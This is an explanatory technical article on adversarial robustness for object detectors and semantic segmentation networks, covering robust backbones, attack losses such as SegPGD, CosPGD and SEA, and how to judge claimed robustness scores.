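# Adversarially robust backbones for object detection and semantic segmentation

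## What a detector or segmentation network takes from its backbone

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it with a class. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Both tasks are forms of dense prediction, because each image requires many outputs. Engineers usually build these networks from an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They remove the classifier's final layer and add new layers that produce boxes or pixel labels. The layers they keep, called the backbone, turn the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers describing what is where in the image.

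For any of these networks, an attacker can compute a change to the pixel values, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the output wrong. Ordinary detectors score close to zero on images altered in this way. Researchers can train an ImageNet classifier to resist such perturbations, though it becomes somewhat less accurate on normal photographs. A backbone taken from such a classifier is called a robust backbone. A detector built on a robust backbone does not necessarily resist perturbations, because much of the detector lies outside the backbone. Following one image through a detector shows this.

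### One image through Faster R-CNN

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) proposed a detector that first picks out regions likely to hold an object and then classifies each one. *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár and colleagues, 2016) added the feature pyramid (FPN) that most later versions include. For example, the input might be a photograph 1,024 pixels wide and 800 high, and the backbone a ResNet-50.

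ResNet-50 is a convolutional network whose stages each halve the resolution of the one before. Its last four stages output the feature maps C2, C3, C4 and C5, which have one position for every 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels of the image in each direction. For a 1024 × 800 image, C2 has 256 × 200 positions and C5 has 32 × 25. The finer maps give more precise locations but contain simple features, while the coarser maps contain features closer to whole objects. When ResNet-50 serves as a classifier, its final layer uses only the average of C5 over all positions, so C2, C3 and C4 affect the output only through C5.

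The feature pyramid passes C5 through a 1×1 convolution (a weighted sum of the channels at each position), doubles the resolution by copying values, and adds the result to a 1×1 convolution of C4. It repeats this step down to C2, then smooths each merged map with a 3×3 convolution. The outputs, P2 to P5, have 256 channels each. "Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection" uses no non-linear functions in these layers, so a perturbation's changes to C2 reach P2 only through weighted sums.

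A small head, the region proposal network, then slides over every level of the pyramid. At each position it starts from three reference boxes of different shapes, called anchors. For each anchor, it outputs a score for whether the box contains an object and four numbers that shift and stretch the box. Each anchor covers 32² pixels on P2, increasing to 512² on P6, a subsampled copy of P5. This photograph has about 205,000 anchors in total. Non-maximum suppression discards boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box too much, and the detector keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. Ren and colleagues kept 300 per image at test time.

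For each surviving box, a second head takes features from a pyramid level chosen by the box's size. A 224 × 224 pixel box uses P4, and a 112 × 112 pixel box uses P3. The head pools those features into a 7 × 7 grid, passes them through two fully connected layers, and outputs class probabilities and a corrected box.

Only the ResNet-50 weights come from ImageNet training. The pyramid and both heads start from random values, and training on detection images then adjusts the network, usually including the backbone. In a Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, which is similar in size to ResNet-50, the backbone has 27.6 million of the 45.3 million weights, but the other layers do more than half of the arithmetic (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023, *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*).

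### One image through UPerNet

*Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the segmentation network UPerNet, built on ResNets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from vision transformers, and paired it with UPerNet. This pairing recurs in the work on robust segmentation.

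For a 512 × 512 image, the ConvNeXt outputs four maps, from 128 × 128 positions down to 16 × 16. The rest of the network is the decoder, which starts with a pyramid pooling module. This module averages the coarsest map over grids of several sizes, giving each position some information about the whole scene. A feature pyramid like the detector's carries that information back to the finer maps. The decoder then resizes all four pyramid levels to 128 × 128, stacks them, fuses them with a convolution, and computes one score per class at each position. Enlarging the scores to full size yields a class for each of the 262,144 pixels.

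Training starts with a ConvNeXt backbone pretrained on ImageNet and a randomly initialized decoder. With ConvNeXt-T, the whole network has about 60 million weights, slightly more than half of them in the decoder.

### How the scores work

Detection scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two 10 × 10 boxes are offset sideways by 2 units, they share 80 square units and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67.

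Suppose the test images contain two dogs and the detector outputs three "dog" boxes. The most confident box overlaps the first dog with an IoU of 0.82, the next covers a bush, and the least confident overlaps the second dog with an IoU of 0.57. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Precision is therefore 1 when the detector finds the first dog (one box, one correct) and 2/3 when it finds the second (three boxes, two correct). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against the share of dogs found, which here is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. Benchmarks sample the curve at fixed points, which shifts the figure slightly, and then average over classes.

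COCO-style AP, named after the COCO detection dataset, repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and takes the mean. In the example, the score is 0.83 at the two loosest thresholds, 0.5 at the next five, where only the first box still counts, and 0 at the three strictest, so the mean is 0.42. Because the same three boxes score 0.83 on AP50 and 0.42 on COCO-style AP, anyone comparing papers first has to check which score each one reports. Li and colleagues focus on AP50, which they consider more practical.

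For segmentation, pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right class. The IoU of a class is the number of pixels correctly labelled as that class divided by the number that either the network or the annotator gave to it, and mIoU is the average over classes. Large areas of road or sky can keep pixel accuracy high even when a network misses every small object. If an image has 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, a network that labels everything road has a pixel accuracy of 90%, but its IoU is 0.9 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so its mIoU is 0.45.

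Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, point to two conventions that matter under attack. mIoU is normally computed from the pooled pixels of the entire test set, not by averaging per-image scores. Many papers also leave out background pixels, which makes little sense when an attacker can alter them too. Croce and colleagues train and score with background as one more class, so their figures are not directly comparable with those that omit it.

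### The budget, the attack and the training objective

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation δ is within the budget ε if it changes no value by more than ε. At ε = 4/255, every red, green and blue value in the image can change at once, each by up to four steps in either direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for a damaging δ inside that limit. It computes how the loss ℒ, the quantity that training normally drives down, responds to each input value, and moves every value a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss:

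$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L})\big)$$

If a step takes a colour value outside the budget, the clip moves it back to the nearest limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value of 120 that every step pushes upwards goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stays there. The attack also keeps every value between 0 and 255 so that the result is a valid image.

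Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For network weights θ, images x and labels y, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimization picks weights that do well even under that perturbation. In practice, each training step perturbs a batch of images to attack the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) justifies this shortcut with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the whole objective. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable function and an exact maximum. Real training usually meets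 neither condition, so the justification rests partly on the paper's observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily. An attack of k steps makes training take about k + 1 times as long.

The objective carries over to dense prediction with a change of loss. For an image with K labelled boxes, Li and colleagues write the detection loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{reg}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)$$

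where the first sum penalises wrong classes and the second, the box regression, penalises misplaced boxes; hats mark the detector's predictions. An attacker can raise either sum or both. For segmentation the loss is a sum over pixels a:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}} = \sum_{a} \ell_{\text{ce}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big)$$

with ℓ_ce the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks.

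### Many outputs, one perturbation

An attack on a classifier succeeds once it changes a single label. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a harder task, in which one perturbation must make the network misclassify every target in an image. The targets are all the pixels in segmentation and all the proposals in detection. The attack must change many targets because of how these tasks are scored. Flipping one pixel in 262,144 has almost no effect on mIoU, and removing one box around a dog achieves little if an overlapping proposal for the same dog survives.

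Attacking all targets at once is difficult because they share the same δ. The gradient of a loss summed over pixels is the sum of the pixels' gradients, which can conflict. Brightening one spot may push a nearby pixel towards the wrong class and hold another in the right one, but PGD can only step in the direction of the net effect. Croce and colleagues describe the task as flipping 100,000 or more pixel decisions at the same time, ideally within a few iterations. Making a single pedestrian vanish is much easier, so a good average score under attack does not guarantee robustness for any particular object.

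This makes it easy to conclude that a dense network is robust when the attack on it was weak, but it doesn't make dense networks safe. It probably also makes adversarial training harder, since training can only correct the errors that its own attack finds.

### The question and the three training routes

Croce and colleagues list an ordinary ConvNeXt-T that classifies 80.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, but 0.0% under attack at ε = 4/255. Its adversarially trained counterpart gets 72.7% without an attack and 49.5% under attack. The question is how much AP50 or mIoU a detector or segmentation network keeps under an end-to-end attack within a stated ε when it is built on the second backbone, compared with the same architecture built on the first.

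There are reasons to doubt that much of a backbone's robustness carries over to the detector or segmentation network. Adversarial training on ImageNet only teaches the network to keep one label per image correct. It does not directly constrain box coordinates or the C2, C3 and C4 feature maps, which pyramids and decoders use position by position. The layers added to the backbone start with no adversarial training, and later training may overwrite what the backbone had learned. In favor of adversarial pretraining, Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs a lot of data, which ImageNet has and most detection datasets lack. The PASCAL VOC training set they use has 16,551 images.

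Experiments on the question differ in where the backbone starts and in which images the second round of training uses.

| Route | Backbone at the start | Detection or segmentation training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start, adversarial training | ordinary ImageNet classifier | on perturbed images |
| Robust start, clean training | adversarially trained ImageNet classifier | on unperturbed images |
| Robust start, adversarial fine-tuning | adversarially trained ImageNet classifier | on perturbed images |

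Most earlier work on robust detectors applied adversarial training to a detector whose backbone was pretrained on clean images. Li and colleagues, for detection, and Croce and colleagues, for segmentation, argue for starting with an adversarially pretrained backbone and then using adversarial fine-tuning.

A team can try any of the three without doing its own ImageNet training. Every common toolkit includes ordinary backbones. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues released a family of robust ResNets with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), and the public collection RobustBench has many other robust models. The architecture has to match the checkpoint. For example, the robust ConvNeXts that Croce and colleagues load have a different first block from the standard design, so their UPerNet keeps that block. The two routes that use adversarial training also need attack code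 and more computing time, but Li and colleagues and Croce and colleagues have published trained robust networks for teams that only want to test one.

Starting from a robust backbone and then training on clean images is by far the easiest experiment to run, because it only requires loading a different weight file into an existing training script. Salman and colleagues tried this with Faster R-CNN and found better AP on clean images, but they did not report how those detectors perform under attack, as Li and colleagues point out.

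## How to attack the network so that its score can be trusted

PGD searches for a damaging perturbation within the budget, but it cannot show that no worse one exists. A published AP50 or mIoU under attack is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case score. In dense prediction, better attacks have often lowered published scores substantially. Several networks with respectable published scores fell to about zero when other researchers changed the step size, the number of iterations or the loss.

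Most of the tests below are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and computes gradients from the outputs all the way back to the pixels. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and uses the network's outputs or perturbations made for a different network.

### Three losses for attacking a detector

The detection loss has a class part and a box part, so an attacker has to choose what to maximize. Li and colleagues run PGD three times on each detector, with a different loss each time. The attack they call A_cls raises only the sum of the class losses, and A_reg raises only the sum of the box losses. The third, A_cwa, raises both together, with a weight for each object:

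$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cwa}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\ell_{\text{reg}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)$$

The weight w_i depends on how many objects of the same class the image contains. Without it, a photograph of nine people and one dog would have nine terms for people and one for the dog, and the attack could neglect the dog.

These losses come from earlier work on defending detectors. Zhang and Wang, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), used the class and box attacks and proposed a training method, MTD. During training, MTD perturbs each image to raise

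$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mtd}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max\{\ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i),\ \ell_{\text{reg}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)\}$$

so each object contributes whichever of its two losses is larger. The class-weighted loss is from CWAT, the method of *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021), which trains on images perturbed to raise it.

Dong, Wei and Lin proposed AARD, also called RobustDet, in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022). It adds a small network, the discriminator, that estimates whether the input is clean or perturbed. Each convolution layer holds several sets of weights and mixes them according to the discriminator's output. In principle, one detector can then process clean images much as an ordinary detector would and use more robust weights for perturbed ones.

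Of the three attacks, A_reg does the least damage to AP50. One likely reason is that AP50 tolerates inaccurate boxes. A 10 × 10 box can slide sideways by 3.3 units, a third of its width, before its IoU with the true box drops below 0.5. Li and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on COCO at ε = 4/255. A_reg lowered its AP50 from 49.3 to 40.5, while A_cls lowered it to 25.5. When the required IoU was raised to 0.75, the detector's score fell from 31.6 to 17.0 under A_reg and to 15.1 under A_cls. A_reg was nearly as harmful as A_cls at this stricter threshold, which fits the explanation. AP50 under A_reg alone therefore greatly overstates a detector's robustness.

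### A smaller step size

The original evaluations of MTD, CWAT and AARD used either a single gradient step or PGD with a step size equal to the whole budget ε. Li and colleagues kept ε at 8/255 and ran 20 steps of ε/4, which had produced the strongest attack when they compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε.

Step size matters because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If the attack starts from the clean image with α = ε = 8/255, the first step moves a colour value up or down by 8 on the 0–255 scale, and every later step either leaves it at the limit or moves it by 8 again. Each value can therefore only be at −8, 0 or +8 relative to the original. With steps of 2, each value has nine possible positions, and the attack can change direction without undoing most of the perturbation.

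For SSD, an early detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass, Li and colleagues measured these AP50 scores on PASCAL VOC:

| Training of the SSD detector | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | A_cwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Adversarial, plain detection loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
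| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Dong, Wei and Lin reported an AP50 of 41.5 for AARD under the class attack. Li and colleagues used the released AARD code and weights and the same ε, changed only the step size, and measured 0.7, slightly worse than the undefended detector. They traced the failure to the discriminator, which recognized only perturbations made of large changes. It missed perturbations built up from several small updates, so the detector presumably treated the image as clean.

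Under a stronger test, MTD and CWAT did not collapse, but neither did clearly better than adversarial training with the plain, unweighted loss. Li and colleagues found the same when they repeated the comparison on Faster R-CNN, where the three methods scored between 18.2 and 19.1 under A_cls. MTD and CWAT both gain much more from a robust backbone than from their special training losses.

Outsiders could have noticed a hint in the table's clean column. The methods that kept about 20 AP50 under attack all lost more than 20 points on clean images, whereas AARD lost less than one. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a defense that appears not to should be tested harder.

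*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) still uses AARD as a baseline for its own defense, which flags perturbed images. The team built a version of AARD on Faster R-CNN and tested it on BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes. Under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255, its COCO-style AP fell from 19.8 to 6.2, while the ordinary Faster R-CNN's fell from 30.2 to 0.18. This does not contradict the re-evaluation, because it concerns a different detector, which the team trained themselves. Its robustness also came with a clean score about a third lower than the ordinary detector's.

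Li and colleagues' own scores are upper bounds too. They did not run AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks on image classifiers, because it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks apply only to classification. They also report a separate score for each of their three attacks. An attacker could use the most damaging of the three on each image, which would probably push the score below all three reported scores.

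### The panoptic case

In panoptic segmentation, a network labels every pixel and also separates individual objects, such as one pedestrian from the next. The usual score, panoptic quality, combines how many segments the network finds with how well their outlines fit. Daza, Pont-Tuset and Arbeláez (2022) published a benchmark of adversarial robustness for this task and an adversarially trained network that scored 15.9 under their attack.

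Li and colleagues suspected the attack was weak, but they could not rerun the test because neither the code nor the trained network was public. Instead, they compared the two attacks on an undefended network of the same type, PanopticFPN with a ResNet-50 backbone, at ε = 4/255. Its panoptic quality was 12.3 under the earlier attack and 1.5 under A_cls. Most of the difference came from the component score for finding segments, which fell from 14.6 to 2.4. The component score for outlines fell proportionally less, from 64.0 to 48.4.

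This shows that the benchmark's attack left 12.3 points of an undefended network's score intact, which makes the defended network's 15.9 hard to interpret. It does not show what the defended network would score under the stronger attack.

### Why cross-entropy is a weak attack loss for segmentation

PGD on a classifier normally maximizes the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Segmentation training sums this loss over all pixels, but the sum is a poor attack loss because the cross-entropy keeps growing on pixels that the attack has already flipped.

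A segmentation network computes a raw score u_k, called a logit, for each class k at each pixel, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities p_k. The gradient of one pixel's cross-entropy with respect to its logits is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{ce}}}{\partial u_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where y is the correct class and the last term is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The size of this gradient determines how strongly the pixel influences the next step of the attack. The pixel's full contribution also depends on how its logits respond to changes in the image.

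With two classes, the gradient has the components p − 1 and 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so its length is √2 · (1 − p). The length is about 0.14 for a pixel that the network still labels correctly with p = 0.9, and about 1.40 for a pixel that the attack has already flipped, with p = 0.01.

- The correct pixel has a gradient of length √2 × 0.1 = 0.14.
- The wrong pixel has a gradient of length √2 × 0.99 = 1.40.

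The pixel that the attack still needs to change has a tenth of the influence of the one that is already misclassified. Lowering the misclassified pixel's probability for the correct class, p, from 0.01 to 0.001 would increase the loss considerably without changing any labels. With more than two classes, a pixel's exact influence depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes, but Croce and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that both grow as p falls towards 0.

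As an attack proceeds, it flips more pixels, and these dominate the sum. Plain PGD can still succeed because the weaker pull on correct pixels accumulates over many steps. With few steps, it stops too early, and the network looks more robust than it is. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found that 100 attack iterations reduced mIoU to near zero for a PSPNet segmentation network that earlier work had adversarially trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

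### SegPGD and CosPGD

The direct remedy is to give the flipped pixels less weight. SegPGD splits the pixels at every step into those the network still labels correctly and those it gets wrong, then maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\sum_{\text{correct}} \ell_{\text{ce}} + \lambda_t\sum_{\text{wrong}} \ell_{\text{ce}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

at step t of T. The first step ignores wrong pixels completely. By the last step, λ is almost 0.5 and the two groups have nearly equal weight.

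Gu and colleagues report that keeping λ at 0 throughout doesn't work well. Once the attack ignores a flipped pixel, nothing stops later changes from flipping it back. They found two other schedules that also rise from 0 towards 0.5 to be about as effective as the linear one.

In the two-pixel example, SegPGD emphasizes the correctly classified pixel only briefly. The misclassified pixel's gradient is ten times as large, so if the probabilities don't change, that pixel has more influence again from step 20 of 100, when λ is only 0.095.

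CosPGD, proposed by Agnihotri and Keuper in 2023, replaces the schedule with a weight for each pixel. It passes the logits through a sigmoid, which squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the correct label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CosPGD}} = \frac{\sigma(u_y)}{\|\sigma(u)\|_2}\;\ell_{\text{ce}}$$

The weight is close to 1 when the correct class clearly leads and close to 0 when another class does. If the two logits in the example are equal and opposite, the weights are 0.95 for the correctly classified pixel and 0.10 for the misclassified one. If these weights are held fixed while taking the gradient, the influences are 0.13 and 0.14, so the two pixels count about equally.

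### The SEA ensemble

Croce and colleagues combine three losses in their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities p and the correct label, written as a vector e_y with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(e_y\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y)$$

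KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has a maximum, and its gradient goes to zero as p, the probability of the correct class, goes to zero. For two classes, the formula in Croce and colleagues' proof gives a gradient of length 0.05 at p = 0.9, 0.19 at p = 0.5, 0.03 at p = 0.01 and 0.005 at p = 0.001. Pixels the network is undecided about now have the most influence on the attack, and a pixel's influence gradually shrinks as the network becomes more confidently wrong about it.

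Masked cross-entropy simply drops misclassified pixels from the loss. Gu and colleagues advise against this setting (λ = 0), and Croce and colleagues acknowledge the same danger of pixels flipping back and forth. Yet among the five individual attacks Croce and colleagues compared, masked cross-entropy gave the lowest pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 cases. They suggest that the better choice of loss depends on the budget ε. When ε is large enough to break the network, flipped pixels end up far from the decision boundary and seldom return, so ignoring them is safe. When ε is small, many pixels sit near the boundary on either side, and the Jensen-Shannon loss balances them better. Their results on a robust UPerNet fit this explanation. At 4/255 the Jensen-Shannon attack was slightly stronger (88.7% pixel accuracy, against 89.2% for the masked attack), while at 12/255 the masked attack was much stronger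 (31.5% against 38.6%).

The table below shows the influence of the two example pixels under each loss. PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so only the ratio within a row matters.

| Attack loss | Correct pixel, p = 0.9 | Wrong pixel, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 1.40 |
| SegPGD, step 1 of 100 | 0.14 | 0 |
| SegPGD, step 100 of 100 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| CosPGD | 0.13 | 0.14 |
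| Jensen-Shannon | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0 |

#### Attacking mIoU

SEA's third loss targets mIoU, which is awkward to attack because it pools pixels from the whole test set. An attack perturbs one image at a time, and the effect of that image on the pooled score depends on all the others. Croce and colleagues get around this with an upper bound. For class s, let TP, FP and FN be the numbers of pixels that the network labels correctly as s, wrongly as s, and wrongly as something else. Then

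$$\mathrm{Acc}_s = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \;\ge\; \frac{TP}{TP + FN + FP} = \mathrm{IoU}_s$$

because dropping FP from the denominator can only make the fraction larger. Acc is the share of the class's pixels that the network gets right. Averaged over classes, it gives the class-balanced accuracy, which can never be lower than mIoU. An attack that drives the balanced accuracy to zero therefore drives mIoU to zero as well.

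The balanced accuracy is also a plain sum over images, in which each correct pixel of class s has weight 1/N_s, where N_s is the number of pixels of that class. In the earlier example of 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel weighs nine times as much as a road pixel, and a network that labels everything road has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, just above its mIoU of 0.45. SEA's third loss is the masked cross-entropy with these weights, using class counts from the training set so that the attack needs no information about the test set.

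#### The shrinking budget and the choice between attacks

SEA replaces PGD with APGD, a version from AutoAttack that adjusts its step size based on how the loss is progressing. Attacks still sometimes got stuck, whichever loss they used. The gradients were sound, since a larger perturbation budget ε reliably drove accuracy to zero. Croce and colleagues therefore start with a budget larger than the test allows and shrink it. For a test at 12/255, the attack runs 90 iterations at 24/255, clips the result to 18/255 and runs 90 more, then clips to 12/255 for the last 120. With the same total of 300 iterations, this schedule beat both a single long run and three restarts of 100 iterations in almost every case, with the largest gains at 12/255.

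After running all three attacks, SEA picks one of the three perturbed versions of each image. For pixel accuracy, it takes the version with the lowest accuracy. mIoU is pooled over all images, so the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the rest, and there are too many combinations to try them all. SEA instead starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU overall. It then goes through the images in random order, switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the mIoU, and repeats until no switch lowers it further, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. This greedy search may miss the worst combination, so the result is still an upper bound on the worst-case mIoU.

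#### What SEA found

DDC-AT (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2021) was among the first attempts at adversarial training for segmentation. It uses extra branches in the network to treat groups of pixels differently. Croce and colleagues tested its PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, where it labels 92.8% of pixels correctly on clean images. At ε = 2/255, that fell to 7.1% under CosPGD, 3.9% under SegPGD and 0.2% under SEA. The network has practically no robustness to any of the three attacks, even at about a quarter of the perturbation size used to train such networks.

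The choice of attack mattered more on networks with some real robustness. These are the pixel accuracy and mIoU of a UPerNet that Croce and colleagues trained at ε = 4/255 from a robust ConvNeXt-T backbone, again on PASCAL VOC:

| ε | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0 / 65.6 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 88.6 / 64.9 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| 12/255 | 56.6 / 26.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

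At the training budget, CosPGD and SEA give scores within a point of each other. At 12/255, three times that budget, the network keeps twice as much pixel accuracy under CosPGD as under SEA, and almost five times the mIoU. A comparison of two networks at 12/255 could easily come out differently depending on which attack each team used.

SEA's advantage comes partly from more computation, since it runs 300 iterations for each of three losses and the other attacks ran 300 in total. But with the same number of iterations, the best of SEA's three attacks still lowered pixel accuracy further than both CosPGD and SegPGD in 15 of 18 cases and tied in the other three. Croce and colleagues wrote their own versions of SegPGD and CosPGD because they had no code from the original teams, but they searched for good step sizes and consulted the CosPGD team.

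### Ten attacks and a different average

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) soon ran a larger test in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation: Trying Harder Pays Off*. They attacked 22 adversarially trained networks at ε = 8/255 with ten attacks and kept the most damaging result for each image. Four of the attacks came from an earlier version of SEA. Two were new and use the Adam optimizer instead of fixed-size gradient steps. The others included ALMAProx, which looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the predictions for 99% of pixels, and DAG, the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues.

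They found that every network trained on batches of half clean and half perturbed images, as in DDC-AT and the training method that Gu and colleagues built on SegPGD, had a pixel accuracy of about 0.5% or less under attack. Networks trained only on perturbed images kept some accuracy under attack, though the PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks among them lost much of their accuracy on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, a PSPNet trained with SegPGD on perturbed images alone had an mIoU of 5.9 under attack and 23.3 on clean images, compared with 68.9 on clean images for an ordinary PSPNet. Croce and colleagues' UPerNets, which also trained only on perturbed images, scored almost as well on clean images as ordinary UPerNets.

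Testing with a single attack can make a network look far more robust than it is. On Cityscapes, one DDC-AT network had a clean score of 49.6 (mIoU computed per image, then averaged). Under DAG with a step size of 0.001 it still scored 45.3, but tripling the step size reduced the score to 20.8. Several other attacks reduced it to below 1, and the combination of ten attacks reduced it to 0.02. No single attack was best against every network, though the SEA attacks were generally the most effective against Croce and colleagues' models.

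#### Small objects

Croce and colleagues' UPerNets were the most robust of the 22 in pixel accuracy. The larger one, with a ConvNeXt-S backbone, kept 70.6% under the ten attacks, close to the 71.0% that Croce and colleagues had measured with SEA alone. The two teams resized images differently, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that SEA had already caused most of the errors that these attacks could cause.

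Halmosi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these networks are not significantly robust, mainly because of how they average the scores. Besides the usual pooled mIoU, they calculated mIoU for each image and took the mean. Under attack, ConvNeXt-T had a pooled mIoU of 32.8 and a per-image mean of 13.2.

Pooling favours large objects. Suppose that, under attack, a model perfectly segments a 9,000-pixel bird in one image but completely misses a 1,000-pixel bird in another. The pooled IoU for birds is 9,000/10,000 = 0.9. The average of the two images' IoUs is 0.5, which better describes an attack that made one of two birds disappear. In the predicted masks that Halmosi and colleagues show, small birds vanish while a large one mostly remains.

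Erased objects may explain only part of the gap. If an attack makes the network predict even one pixel of a class that is absent from an image, that class gets an IoU of 0 for that image, so a few scattered errors can sharply lower the image-wise score. Both averages are worth reporting because a user who cares about distant pedestrians needs different information from one who cares about the drivable road surface.

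Pixel accuracy can also mislead because 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set are background. A network that labelled every pixel background would score 74% under any attack, which is higher than the robust UPerNet's 71.7% at 8/255. The UPerNet's mIoU of 34.6% is better evidence that it still recognizes objects, because the all-background network would have an mIoU of only 3.5% (0.74 divided by 21 classes).

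#### A newer attack

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EroSeg, an attack that starts with the pixels that are easiest to flip. At first it attacks only correctly labelled pixels on which the network's confidence is below 0.8. This threshold rises to 0.91 after one step and above 0.99 after five, so the attack spreads from uncertain regions, such as object edges, into more stable ones. EroSeg also weights foreground pixels at 0.7 and background pixels at 0.3.

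Song and colleagues report that EroSeg beats PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD at every number of iterations they tried, and lowers mIoU on PASCAL VOC to below 3 within ten iterations. But the comparison appears to use undefended networks and omits SEA, so the result does little to show whether EroSeg is a stronger test of a robust network.

They also use EroSeg for adversarial training, but evaluate the trained networks less rigorously than the 2024 standard, with at most 20 steps of PGD and another older attack, CW. Their best DeepLabv3 on PASCAL VOC has an mIoU of 39.9 under 10 steps of PGD and 26.6 under 20. Because doubling the steps lowers the score by a third, the score has not converged and could fall much further with more steps.

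### A checklist for a claimed score

- **Budget.** The claim should state ε and give scores at several larger values, which should eventually reach zero. If the score levels off instead, the network is probably hiding useful gradients from the attack, a problem known as gradient masking.
- **Gradient path.** The attack should compute gradients through everything that runs at test time, including any discriminator or denoising step. An attack on a frozen backbone's features answers a different question.
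- **Steps.** The step size should be well below ε, and the authors should have tried several. More iterations should barely change the result. For SEA on the robust UPerNet, going from 300 to 500 iterations lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points.
- **Losses.** For a detector, the minimum is an attack on the class loss and one on the combined loss. For segmentation, plain cross-entropy is not enough. At least one loss should differ from the one used in training, since adversarial training of detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective, budget and loss, and may not carry over to others, as *LipSSD* (2026) cautions.
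- **Score.** For detection, look for COCO-style AP beside AP50. For segmentation, look for pooled and image-wise mIoU, with a statement of whether background counts.
- **Released weights.** Gu and colleagues reported an mIoU of 17.0 at 8/255 for a PSPNet trained with SegPGD, measured with 100 iterations of their own attack. The network was not public, so Halmosi and colleagues retrained one from the published code, and it scored 0.02.
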